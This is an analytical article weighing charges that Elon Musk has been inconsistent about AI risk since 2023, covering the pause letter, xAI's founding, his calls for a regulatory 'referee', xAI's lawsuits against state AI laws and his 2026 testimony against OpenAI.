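# Elon Musk's statements on AI risk since 2023 and the charge of inconsistency

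## The March 2023 pause letter and the founding of xAI

Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, has warned for more than a decade that advanced artificial intelligence could destroy humanity. Since 2023 he has also run xAI, which builds advanced AI and makes the chatbot Grok. xAI has been part of SpaceX since February 2026.

In 2014 Musk told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that "with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon", and in 2017 he told a meeting of US governors that AI threatened civilization in a way that car accidents and faulty drugs did not (Pastis, 2023). He also called unregulated AI "more dangerous than nukes", a line that a supporter of a pause repeated in the mailing-list post *Open letter urging to pause AI*. In December 2015 Musk co-founded OpenAI, the lab that later made ChatGPT. He left its board in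 February 2018 after a dispute over who would control it, according to a court filing by OpenAI (2025).

Critics accuse Musk of inconsistency in three ways. The first charge is that his companies do what he says is too dangerous to do. The second is that his warnings serve his own interests by slowing competitors. OpenAI's lawyers made this charge in the same filing, alleging that Musk set out to bring down OpenAI and build a rival. The third is that his account of the danger changes with the circumstances. OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt hinted at this in court in April 2026 when, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026), he implied that Musk worried more about safety whenever somebody else was in charge.

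### From the Nevada filing to Grok

Musk registered X.AI Corporation in Nevada on 9 March 2023, with himself as sole director, as Fox Business' *Elon Musk launches new artificial intelligence company, X.AI* reported in April. On 14 March OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most powerful AI model available to the public.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, dated the pause letter 22 March, and it became public on 29 March. More than 1,000 people had signed by then, according to *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes* (Perrigo, 2023). Besides Musk, they included the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and several well-known AI researchers. Like Musk, the signatory Emad Mostaque had an AI business; he ran the image-generation company Stability AI.

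The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The pause had to be "public and verifiable" and include "all key actors". If the labs could not arrange it quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, subject to independent audit and strict enough to make a system "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also called for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, and liability for harm caused by AI.

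The letter left room for work on systems no more powerful than GPT-4. Two days later, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) confirmed that the institute was not asking anyone to stop AI research in general or to withdraw products already on the market. The FAQs were less clear about how to identify a more powerful system. There was no agreed measure of a model's power, and the institute suggested only that the pause could apply to training runs above some amount of computation.

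The FLI letter included a sentence that was odd for Musk to endorse. It said that decisions about whether to build minds that might outnumber and replace us "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders."

Reporters found the Nevada papers on Friday 14 April, and IndustryWeek's *Elon Musk Forms X.AI Artificial Intelligence Company* (2023) pointed out the clash with the call for a pause. Silicon Republic relayed a Business Insider report that Musk had just bought 10,000 graphics processors, the chips used to train large models. On 13 April, Musk had recorded an interview with the Fox News host Tucker Carlson, which aired on 17 April. He told Carlson that AI was more dangerous than bad aircraft design or bad car production because, however small one thinks the probability is, "it has the potential of civilization destruction". He then announced his own AI, TruthGPT. Fortune (2023) reported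 that he also complained that ChatGPT had a liberal bias, which his product would counter.

Musk's statements in April 2023 are the first to give some support to the charge that he changed his view. In his 2014 speech he warned about loss of control, and by April 2023 he was also warning about the politics of a competitor's chatbot. The two worries are compatible, and Musk kept the first throughout, but they call for different remedies. A chatbot with different politics might address the second but does nothing obvious about the first.

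Musk publicly launched xAI on 12 July, fifteen weeks after the letter came out, with the stated goal to "understand the true nature of the universe". The company had recruited from Google's DeepMind and from Microsoft. It had also taken on Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, as an adviser, so it started with a link to people who took the danger seriously. FLI had cited Hendrycks' work in the letter, and he had stood by the letter when other researchers objected to being cited, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

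Grok followed on 4 November. *Meet Grok* (Pringle, 2023) summarized xAI's own results, in which the underlying model, Grok-1, beat an older version of ChatGPT but fell short of GPT-4. xAI had trained Grok-1 for two months. It attributed the gap to the much larger amounts of data and computing power behind GPT-4.

### What the critics charged

Some critics pointed to Musk's conduct at Twitter. On the day the letter appeared, Bove (2023) noted in *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams* that Twitter had cut its ethical AI team in November 2022, less than a week after Musk became chief executive. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist at the University of Connecticut whose research FLI had cited, told Reuters it was "pretty rich" for Musk to sign a letter warning of machines spreading "propaganda and untruth", given reports that misinformation on Twitter had risen since he bought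 it.

The cut to the Twitter team is fairly weak evidence about the letter. The team studied issues such as political bias on a social network, which have little to do with human extinction, and several other large technology companies were shrinking similar teams in the same months. Dori-Hacohen's narrower point is stronger, because FLI had itself cited a flood of untruth as an example of the risk.

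The investor Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, has accused Musk of acting against his own words. At a conference in April 2025, Hoffman objected that Musk was trying to stop OpenAI's move to for-profit status "while he's accelerating his own efforts" at xAI, and said Musk had a "complete lack of credibility", as Jones (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman*. Hoffman was talking about Musk's lawsuit, but the objection also applies to the letter, because there too Musk asked others to stop while getting his own effort under way. Hoffman had a stake in the dispute as an early investor in OpenAI and a co-founder of another AI company, Inflection AI. He had also opposed the pause itself, as Fortune (2023) reported that September.

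At the 2026 trial, Savitt asked Musk why he had not disclosed xAI when he signed the letter. Musk answered that it was "just an open, non-binding letter" that hundreds of other people had signed, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, a copy of The Verge's live coverage. That report places the signing shortly before xAI's incorporation, but the Nevada filing shows that the company was already thirteen days old on the date the letter bears and almost three weeks old when the letter became public. This makes the omission look worse. But although the incorporation only became news in April, the press already knew roughly what Musk was planning. Bove's article of 29 March mentions reports that he was hiring people to build Twitter's own version of ChatGPT.

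The Musk Foundation also gives money to FLI. Reuters at first called it the primary donor, then corrected that to "a major donor". Another Reuters story cited the European Union's transparency register, which also lists Founders Pledge and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation as donors; *Grok This*, a blog post that calls Musk's position "absolutely disingenuous", quotes the passage. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, told Reuters that Musk had no role in drafting the letter and called the idea that Musk was trying to slow the competition "quite hilarious". According to FLI's FAQ, its staff wrote the text in consultation with AI experts such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the other signatories learned of it only when FLI asked them to sign. FLI is hardly neutral about its own letter. Still, nobody has produced evidence that Musk shaped the text, and a sincere donor would be as likely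 as a scheming one to give to an organization that already shared his stated fears.

The better argument for the self-interest charge rests on where FLI set the threshold, and doesn't depend on whether Musk wrote any of the letter. GPT-4 was the frontier in March 2023, so a pause on training anything more powerful would have stopped only the labs that were ready to go past it, which FLI described as "a very small pool of actors". xAI, then three weeks old, was not one of them. It could have hired researchers, bought chips, collected data and trained models up to GPT-4's level while the leading labs were paused.

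xAI could have kept every term of the pause in 2023 without changing its plans. A six-month pause from 29 March would have ended on 29 September. In that time Musk launched the company and assembled its team. If Grok-1's two months of training ran up to its announcement, they began only in early September. The model was still below the letter's threshold.

That fact means xAI did not do in 2023 what the letter asked labs not to do, so the charge that Musk's actions contradicted his words fails for that year if read strictly. The charge is stronger if read more loosely, because FLI described the pause as "stepping back from the dangerous race" and Musk founded a rival to the leading labs. The same fact also supports a different charge against Musk, because it means the pause he demanded would have restricted his rivals but not him.

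A six-month pause would have narrowed the gap between Musk's xAI and the leading labs without closing it. FLI said in its FAQ that six months was too short for others to catch up. It was responding to a worry about other countries, but Grok-1 supports the same estimate for xAI, since the model still trailed GPT-4 in November. However, FLI asked for *at least* six months, with government action as a fallback, and a longer pause would have helped a newcomer more. Any newcomer would have benefited in the same way from any cap on the leaders, so the benefit alone is poor evidence of a motive.

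### Musk's replies

Musk has twice given much the same explanation for signing the letter. At the VivaTech conference in France in June 2023, he said, "I didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause", and added that he had wanted to state his view for the record (Mollman 2023, *Elon Musk 'didn't think anyone would actually agree' to A.I. pause*). On 5 November, the day after xAI announced Grok, an X user raised the apparent hypocrisy. Musk replied, "I signed on to that letter knowing it was futile", and said he had just wanted to be on record as recommending a pause.

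It is plausible that Musk believed this in March, as plenty of other people did. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the pause "sort of a collective action problem" and guessed that FLI meant it mainly to start a conversation. Aidan Gomez, who ran the AI company Cohere, thought it "not plausibly implementable", and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to warn about the technology, expected the research to go on in China regardless. The reply is also consistent with registering a company before the letter came out, since someone who expected the race to continue would have no reason to wait for the letter's outcome.

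However, both explanations date from after the letter, when it was already plain that the labs were not going to stop. And if Musk was sure the pause would fail, recommending it committed him to nothing. That answers the charge that he broke his word, but only because it means he had promised little, and it makes his signature nearly worthless as evidence of what he would do if a pause were really on offer.

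His other defence is that joining the race could make AI safer. "I think this might be the best path to safety," Musk told Carlson about TruthGPT, according to Fox News' *Elon Musk sits down exclusively with Tucker Carlson*. He argued that an AI that cared about understanding the universe would probably leave humans alive because "we are an interesting part of the universe". In July, xAI announced the same goal in almost the same words.

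The first difficulty with the argument is that somebody has to give the AI this concern and make it stick. The letter Musk had signed three weeks earlier describes systems that "not even their creators" can understand, predict or reliably control. If that is right, developers who want to build a curious AI may not get one. If developers can in fact choose what a powerful AI cares about, it is hard to see why they should pick curiosity and hope that human survival follows, rather than pick human survival itself. Musk might say that curiosity is simpler to aim for or harder to corrupt. He may be right, but that is a technical claim that needs support, and in July 2023 xAI's website had little beyond a list of people and a goal, as Pastis observed.

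Even if xAI succeeded, being interesting would not give humans much protection. Biologists find mice interesting and harm them in experiments. An AI that wanted to learn about humans might experiment on them, or keep a few thousand and use the rest of the planet for something else, without annihilating humanity in either case. The energy and material that keep eight billion people alive could also go into telescopes and computers, so humans would need to be more interesting than the best other use of those resources, even after the AI had studied them thoroughly.

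Musk's argument also shifts somewhat between two senses of "truth". In his complaint about ChatGPT, a truth-seeking AI is one that gives blunt answers on political subjects, while the safety argument requires one that wants to understand the cosmos. Training for one doesn't produce the other, and in November xAI advertised something nearer to the first, a bot with a "rebellious streak" that would take on "spicy questions".

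The remaining argument for xAI is simpler and does not depend on curiosity. If others are going to build advanced AI anyway, it is better for someone who fears it to be among the leaders. That is a respectable position, and Musk did not invent it in 2023. By OpenAI's account, the July 2015 dinner that led to its founding was about whether a new lab could compete with DeepMind, so Musk was already combining warnings with building eight years before xAI. This counts against the idea that he discovered the danger only when OpenAI got ahead. But he helped found OpenAI on this reasoning, and by 2023 he was publicly attacking it for its turn to profit. He therefore had more reason than most people to doubt that another well-intentioned entrant would make the race safer.

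### Calling for a pause while building

Whatever the merits of xAI's approach, can a person honestly ask everyone to stop building AI and keep building it until they do? In an example with invented numbers, Musk's payoff is 3 if everyone pauses, 1 if everyone builds, and 0 if he alone pauses. His payoff for building while his rivals pause can be set first at 2 and then at 4.

| Musk's payoff (illustration) | Rivals pause | Rivals build |
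|---|---|---|
| Musk pauses | 3 | 0 |
| Musk builds | 2 or 4 | 1 |

If the rivals build, Musk gets 1 by building and 0 by pausing, so he builds whatever the value of the payoff left open. He would much rather have the 3 he gets if everyone pauses, so he also has good reason to call for a general pause. Doing both is therefore not in itself inconsistent. Some supporters of the letter reasoned similarly about the labs in general. Mati, a writer on the forum LessWrong, thought a pause by individual labs would probably have done harm, but still wanted humanity to get better at pausing together.

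Whether Musk's call for a pause was sincere or tactical depends on the open number, his payoff from building while his rivals pause. If it is 2, the call is sincere, because he does best by pausing if they do. If *p* is the chance that they pause, then pausing is worth 3*p* to him and building is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so pausing is better when *p* is above one half. If the number is 4, the call is tactical. Building is then worth 1 + 3*p*, which is more than 3*p* at every value of *p*, so he builds whatever his rivals do and would most like them to stop. By his own account, Musk put *p* somewhere near zero, so he would have built in the spring of 2023 in either case.

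The numbers don't account for the added harm of having more firms in the race. FLI wanted "all key actors" to agree to a pause, and each serious new lab makes that agreement harder to reach. Even if Musk was sincere, he would have to weigh this harm against whatever good xAI might do. The harm was probably small in 2023, when xAI was well behind the leaders.

Musk's response to a proposed binding pause on xAI would help show whether his support for a pause is sincere or tactical. A refusal would be damning because it would mean he preferred the race to a general halt, which is very hard to reconcile with his talk of the destruction of civilization. Acceptance would be weaker evidence, since even a tactical Musk would sign a pause that included xAI if the only alternative were everyone building. Better evidence of sincerity would be Musk turning down a pause that stopped his rivals but spared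 xAI in favor of one that stopped xAI as well.

The March 2023 letter would not have slowed xAI in its first months, because the company had nothing near GPT-4's level to halt. Musk would therefore have been happy to sign whether he was sincerely worried about AI risk or wanted to slow his competitors. His endorsement of a slowdown in September 2026 is better evidence of his motives, because by then xAI had large training runs of its own to slow.

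## Calls for a referee: the US Senate and the UK summit, 2023

Musk called for a "referee" twice in the autumn of 2023, first in Washington and then in London. He meant a government body that would oversee AI companies in the interest of public safety. Unlike a six-month pause, such a regulator would eventually have had power over xAI as well as its rivals.

### The Senate forum

Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, a Democrat, convened the first "AI Insight Forum" behind closed doors on 13 September 2023. *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* (Miller, 2023) puts attendance at 22 guests and more than 65 senators, who had to listen without asking questions. The guests included Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google and Bill Gates, as well as civil rights and labor groups. Each guest had three minutes to speak before a group discussion.

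Schumer asked the guests whether government should have a role in overseeing AI, and said afterwards that "every single person raised their hands" (Jalonick and O'Brien, *Chuck Schumer says he asked Musk, Gates and others*, 2023). Musk remembered "almost everyone" raising their hands. Raising a hand did not commit anyone to a particular rule. Arvind Krishna, the head of IBM, opposed the licenses that some other companies wanted, and the guests disagreed about whether the country needed a new agency.

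Musk called AI a double-edged sword, according to a person in the room cited in *Elon Musk tells senators AI is a double-edged sword* (Edgerton, 2023). He spoke of data centers big enough to see from space, and told the senators to worry about "deeper AI" rather than self-driving cars. This distinction suited Tesla, which has a large stake in self-driving, but it put xAI's whole business in the category he had told them to worry about.

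Outside, Musk told reporters that the key point was the need for a referee, because games go better when someone makes the players obey the rules. He thought the US would probably end up with an AI agency like those that regulate aviation and communications. "There is some chance above zero that AI will kill us all," he added, though he thought the chance was low. Asked whether Congress was ready to regulate, he said "not yet". Fox Business' *Musk says AI industry needs a 'referee'* reports all these remarks.

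Musk then described how he thought regulation should develop. "It starts with insight," he said, which would come from a group formed to understand the situation. Proposed rules would follow, then objections from industry, then "sort of a consensus" that would become law or regulation.

This plan is much slower than the pause letter's, which had a government moratorium as its fallback. It also gives companies their say before any rule binds them. A company that wanted to stall would like that, but so would anyone who thought Congress might write bad rules about a technology it didn't understand. Miller found wide agreement that Congress was not ready to draft detailed legislation. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had already proposed a faster option, an oversight body that could audit certain AI systems before licensing them. Hawley skipped the forum, calling it a "giant cocktail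 party for big tech".

### The conversation with Rishi Sunak

The British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the US and China, signed a declaration warning that AI could cause catastrophic harm. On the evening of 2 November, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, interviewed Musk at Lancaster House in London. The magazine Skeptic later published a lightly edited transcript of much of the interview.

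Sunak said that companies and governments at the summit had agreed that governments should ideally test models before their release, and asked what else governments should do. Musk said that government should play a role "when public safety is at risk", which was not the case for most software but might be for digital superintelligence. He said he knew regulators well from his work in cars, rockets and satellites, and disagreed with fewer than one percent of their rules. In his view, people in Silicon Valley who had never dealt with regulators feared that oversight would crush innovation and slow them down. Musk agreed that it "will be annoying" but said that "having a referee is a good thing".

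Sunak wondered whether governments could move fast enough. Musk said AI's capability was growing at least fivefold a year and perhaps tenfold, and that government was not used to that speed. At those rates, AI would become 25 to 100 times as capable if his sequence from insight to law took two years. Musk answered that even without firm rules or a way to enforce them, it would be "very powerful" for governments to have insight and to raise concerns publicly. That role would be weaker than a referee's, and Sunak replied, "hopefully we can do better than that".

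Musk expected AI to bring "a future of abundance". "There will come a point where no job is needed," he said, and people would have a "universal high income". But he also compared AI to a magic genie, noting that stories about genies who grant every wish usually end badly. He expected the good to outweigh the bad, but put the chance of AI going wrong at "not zero percent".

He also worried about humanoid robots, which, unlike cars, can follow a person up stairs. DatacenterDynamics quoted him calling for a "hardwired local cutoff that you can't update from the Internet". This is sensible for a robot in the same room, since a bad software update could not disable the switch. It would help much less with the giant data centers he had described to the senators, where the system may be far away and the people in charge may not know that anything is wrong.

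### Complaints about the interview

Several British critics thought the conversation had little substance. The Spectator's *The banality of Elon's chat with Rishi* (2023) called it "essentially banal", and The New European called it "mostly asinine". The New Statesman, whose writer was in the room, reported that the press could not ask questions and that Musk's own platform, X, had the exclusive broadcast rights.

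The complaint about vagueness is partly fair. In his public remarks in the two cities, Musk did not say which models the referee would cover, what tests they would have to pass, or what would happen to a company that failed. Public remarks don't need the detail of a bill, but almost every company at the Senate forum could have accepted a referee described so loosely.

Others objected that talk of extinction crowded out harms that AI was already causing. Deborah Raji, a researcher on algorithmic bias and the only academic at the Senate forum, told Jalonick and O'Brien that she had tried to draw attention to existing harms. GZERO Media's *OK, Doomer* (2023) raised the same worry about the summit, citing discrimination in hiring, but noted that regulators can work on both. Musk did bring up deepfakes with Sunak, but mainly to show how fast the technology was improving. His limited attention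 to present harms reflects his priorities, but it isn't inconsistent, because he had never claimed that they were his main concern.

### Did Musk change his view?

DatacenterDynamics contrasted Musk's "tech-utopian" mood in November with what it described as his April prediction that civilization would be destroyed. He had actually told Tucker Carlson only that AI had the potential to destroy it. GZERO Media, which accused Musk of having "long played it both ways", made his November remarks sound more contradictory than they were by quoting him as calling AI potentially "the most destructive force in history". The transcript has "disruptive".

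The view Musk expressed barely changed during 2023. In April he described a catastrophe as possible, in September as unlikely but "above zero", and in November as "not zero percent". Expecting a good outcome is consistent with fearing a bad one. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 1 percent would expect things to go well, but with eight billion people alive, the expected loss would still be 80 million lives, which is ample reason to want a regulator.

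Musk's emphasis did shift, and critics can reasonably complain about that. The Carlson interview would have frightened a listener much more than the Sunak conversation. But it is hard to tie the shift to Musk's interests, because he had a product to promote both times, TruthGPT in April and Grok two days after he spoke to Sunak. He also wasn't simply pleasing his host. Sunak asked about jobs hoping to reassure people, and was visibly uncomfortable with the answer, as Henshall (2023) described in *Elon Musk Tells Rishi Sunak AI Will Eliminate the Need for Jobs*.

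Musk's remarks about regulation in general are better evidence that he was playing to the audience. The New Statesman noted that less than a month before he told Sunak he agreed with the vast majority of regulations, he had posted that civilization was "being slowly strangled to death one regulation at a time". Someone can think that nearly every rule is reasonable and that together they are ruinous, but Musk told Sunak only the first part.

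A few hours before the interview, Musk also posted a cartoon about the summit. According to The Irish Times' *AI will render all jobs obsolete, Elon Musk tells AI safety summit*, it showed the UK, the US, Europe and China voicing concern about AI while secretly wanting to develop it first. Musk's critics accuse him of roughly the same thing. On stage, he thanked Sunak for the summit and said it would go down in history.

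### What Musk did about actual rules

Readers can compare the referee Musk asked for with the AI rules governments have written or drafted since 2023.

| Rule | Main subject | Response |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | Severe harm from powerful models | Musk supported it |
| EU code of practice, safety chapter (2025) | Severe harm from powerful models | xAI signed |
| EU code of practice, other two chapters (2025) | Transparency and copyright | xAI did not sign |
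| California's AB 2013 (in force 2026) | Disclosure of training data | xAI sued |
| Colorado's SB 205 (passed 2024) | Discrimination | xAI sued |
| Minnesota's "nudification" ban (2026) | AI-made nude images of real people | xAI sued |
| Draft US executive order (May 2026) | Dangerous capabilities of frontier models | Musk reportedly lobbied against it |

Musk's support for California's SB 1047 is the best evidence that he meant what he said. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to develop or exceeded a computing-power threshold. Developers would have had to test these models for safety and be able to shut them down at once, and the state could have taken action over "severe harm", according to Quartz. Fortune (2024) reported that Musk posted on 26 August 2024 that it was "a tough call and will make some people upset", but that California should probably pass the bill.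 OpenAI opposed it.

By supporting SB 1047, Musk backed a burden on his own company, even if a cynic could say he was happy to see OpenAI regulated. The pause letter had left xAI free to catch up, but the bill set its threshold at a fixed amount of money or computation, and xAI could hardly have reached the frontier without crossing it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, so xAI never had to comply with it.

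The European Union's code of practice is a voluntary guide to complying with its AI Act. xAI signed the chapter on safety and security in July 2025 but not the chapters on transparency and copyright. The company said parts of the Act and the code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and called the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach", according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The European Commission lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the companies that signed all three chapters.

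xAI's choice of chapters fits a coherent position. A person can want strict rules against catastrophe and still think that governments should leave a chatbot's opinions and a company's data alone. In its suit against Colorado, filed in April 2026, xAI argued that the state's anti-discrimination law violated free speech by making developers "embed the state's preferred views" in their systems, as Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law* (2026) reported. The US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side, and in May Colorado replaced the law with a narrower one. Nothing in Musk's call for a referee obliged him to support the original.

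California's training data law, AB 2013, is a little more awkward for Musk. It requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. xAI sued in December 2025, calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). In March 2026 a judge refused to block the law, and xAI appealed. Anthropic and OpenAI were meanwhile working to comply, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*. Musk had said that regulation should start with insight, yet his company was fighting a law whose purpose was to provide it. In xAI's defense, a summary of training data reveals little about whether a model could cause a disaster, and a company could show its data to a regulator in confidence without giving it to competitors.

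A Minnesota law bars companies from letting users create realistic nude images of identifiable people. Legislators passed it 197 to 1, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office in *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). xAI, whose chatbot Grok had already caused a scandal with such images, sued on 27 July 2026, five days before the law took effect. The company argued that the ban restricted free speech and that its image tool already had "rigorous protections". A district judge twice refused to block the law, but a federal appeals court put it on hold on 2 October while the case continues (MPR News, *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit*, 2026).

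The appeals court's order suggests that xAI's legal argument is serious. The suit still fits badly with what Musk told Sunak in London, where his test for government action was public safety, not extinction. Sexual images made without consent, some of them of children, harm members of the public, though far less gravely than extinction would. The suit may fit a narrower principle, but he did not state one to Sunak.

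xAI's other objection in Colorado was to state laws as such. It complained of regulation "in a patchwork across the country", in a statement quoted by Insurance Journal's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sues Colorado Over State’s New AI Law* (2026). This is the closest that Musk or xAI seems to have come to a position on federal pre-emption, in which a national law would override the states' own. The argument counts equally against SB 1047, which was also a state law, and OpenAI had used a version of it against that bill. Musk could say that catastrophic risk is too urgent to wait for Congress. Still, a danger that crosses state lines is, if anything, a better candidate for a single national rule than discrimination or nude images.

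In May 2026 the White House came close to adopting a national process. President Trump was about to sign an order under which AI companies would voluntarily give federal agencies their frontier models up to 90 days before release, so the government could test them for dangerous capabilities. He called off the signing ceremony on 21 May, hours before it was due to start. Musk, Zuckerberg and Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks had each warned him in the preceding day that the reviews could slow AI development, according to Washington Post and Politico reports cited by The Decoder. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated they favored the vetting.

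These are press accounts of private calls, so they deserve some caution. If accurate, they are the most damaging item in Musk's record on regulation. The order dealt with dangerous capabilities, so he can't justify his opposition as a defense of free speech or trade secrets. It was voluntary, and it closely resembled the testing Sunak described to him at Lancaster House. Musk said there that the fear of being slowed down came from people who had never dealt with a regulator, and that a referee was worth the annoyance.

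Musk may have objected only to the details. A ninety-day review is long in AI, and Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported unresolved questions about how the tests would affect sharing models with allied countries. The order Trump signed on 2 June gave the government up to a month and remained voluntary. If Musk wanted a shorter review rather than the end of the plan, the signed order roughly gave him that.

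The government also had fewer people to do the testing. Ars Technica's *Trump plan to test AI models has a problem* (2026) blamed DOGE, the cost-cutting operation Musk led in 2025, for gutting the security teams involved. DOGE cut staff across the government, so the cuts need not reflect any view about AI, but they weakened the first step of Musk's plan.

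## OpenAI, xAI and the charge in court, 2026

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went before a jury in Oakland, California, in late April 2026, a few weeks before he reportedly lobbied against the White House testing order. He testified over three days and had to explain why he had helped found OpenAI as a charity and then founded xAI as a business.

Musk had first sued in a California state court in February 2024, but withdrew that complaint a day before a judge was due to hear OpenAI's request to dismiss it, Time reported. He filed again in federal court that August. The defendants were OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman, its president Greg Brockman, and Microsoft, which had invested heavily in the company. Musk accused OpenAI's leaders of betraying a shared plan for a nonprofit that would guide AI for the good of humanity. Altman accused Musk of trying to hobble OpenAI to benefit his own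 AI company, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

Musk asked for as much as $134 billion in damages, the removal of Altman and Brockman, and the reversal of OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit, completed in October 2025. Associated Press' *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) noted that the damages were to go to OpenAI's charitable arm, so Musk would not have received them. But xAI would still have gained if a competitor lost its leaders and its corporate structure. The remedies he sought therefore fit both sides' accounts of his motive.

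Musk could have been right about what OpenAI had done even if he was trying to hurt a competitor. Fortune (2025) reported that in April 2025 twelve former OpenAI employees asked to file a brief that also accused the company of abandoning its nonprofit roots.

### Musk's part in founding OpenAI

Musk told the jury that he wanted OpenAI to be a "counterpoint" to Google, which had "all the money, all the computers and all the talent" for AI. He repeated his story that Google's co-founder Larry Page had called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans than about a potentially sentient AI. According to SecurityWeek's *Worries About AI’s Risks to Humanity Loom Over the Trial*, Musk said he could have made OpenAI an ordinary company, but "I deliberately chose this, for the public good".

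Savitt, OpenAI's lawyer, first asked Musk about his funding of OpenAI. At its launch in 2015, OpenAI said that Musk had committed to giving as much as $1 billion over time, and in 2023 Musk posted that he had given $100 million. After trying several times to avoid the question, Musk told Savitt, "In strict monetary terms, I contributed $38 million." He said he had also contributed his ideas and reputation, and that he had started to lose trust in the team around 2017. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) gives the fullest account of this part of the testimony.

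The shortfall is embarrassing for Musk, but a donor who loses faith in a charity can reasonably stop giving. A plan from 2017 is more awkward. The founders were considering creating a for-profit subsidiary to pay for research and giving Musk a majority stake in it. He would have named four of its twelve directors, while Altman, Brockman and the scientist Ilya Sutskever would each have had one seat. Musk testified that his stake was meant to shrink quickly as new investors came in. The plan collapsed when the other founders raised concerns about it, which Musk called the "final straw".

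His account of the dilution is arithmetically plausible. If he had started with a hypothetical 55 percent and new investors had then taken a fifth of the enlarged company, his share would have fallen to 44 percent. However, as majority owner he would have had a large say in when that happened, and a founder can keep control with less than half the shares. Altman gave a very different account of Musk's aims. He testified that Musk had pushed for either a controlling stake or a merger with Tesla and wanted control to pass to his children after his death, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). If that is right, Musk did not expect to lose control within a few years. Brockman testified that Musk had said "people needed to know he was in charge".

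Altman and Brockman were defendants with a great deal to lose, so their memories deserve the same suspicion as Musk's. The documents are harder to dismiss. In March 2024 OpenAI had published emails showing that Musk had long favored dropping its nonprofit status, Fortune (2024) reported. Other documents helped Musk, including a journal his lawyers obtained in which Brockman had written that it would be "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit and cut Musk out, according to the Daily Journal.

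The 2017 plan shows that Musk was willing to have a profit-making company build advanced AI, at least with himself in charge, though it doesn't show that he was indifferent to safety. Altman told the court that the founders had started OpenAI partly because "we didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as capable as people at most tasks.) If Musk feared one company controlling AGI, a subsidiary under his own control was a strange remedy, unless he thought himself much more trustworthy than Google's founders.

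### "Some safety risk"

Musk told his lawyer, Steven Molo, that the only way to stop AI from "killing us all" was to keep profit-seekers away from it. Axios quoted him as saying that the people building AGI should be "unencumbered by having to create financial returns".

On 29 April, Savitt asked whether operating an AI company for profit was a safety risk. Musk said it "creates some safety risk". Savitt asked whether xAI suffered from that risk, and Musk said yes.

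Musk's candid admission does him little harm by itself. Nearly everything an AI lab does carries some risk, and he could think that xAI does enough good to justify its share. But he had told Molo that the *only* way to survive is to keep AI away from people seeking profit. That claim rules out this defense, because if it is true, xAI should not exist. He used it against OpenAI again when Savitt asked what he knew about the company's safety protocols. By Axios' account, he answered that OpenAI couldn't be safe because it sought to make a profit, which would mean that xAI can't be safe either.

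Savitt also brought up OpenAI's "safety card", and Musk, smiling, wondered why anyone would put safety on a card. The phrase is an informal name for a system card, the report a developer publishes on a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Ars Technica's *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* (2026) counted the answer among his mistakes, because xAI issues such documents itself. xAI calls them model cards, though, so he may not have recognized the term. His answer about the protocols is more telling, because he had come to court to say that OpenAI was neglecting safety, and when asked for specifics he inferred it from the company's corporate form.

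Musk's main defense was that he objected to turning a nonprofit into a for-profit company, which he called "having your cake and eating it too", and had never opposed for-profit AI companies in general. He also had no objection to the investments OpenAI took through its for-profit arm in 2019 and 2021, because investors' returns were capped, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). He said a very high cap would make OpenAI "really a for-profit at that point".

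This distinction is a good answer to one kind of hypocrisy charge. Turning a charity into a business may wrong its donors in a way that starting a business with investors' money does not. Musk can therefore run xAI for profit and still complain that OpenAI broke its word.

But the distinction has nothing to do with safety. If the need for financial returns leads companies to cut corners on safety, it will do so whether or not they began as charities. OpenAI's conversion and xAI's founding each added a profit-seeking lab to the race. The charge that Musk does what he calls too dangerous therefore still applies.

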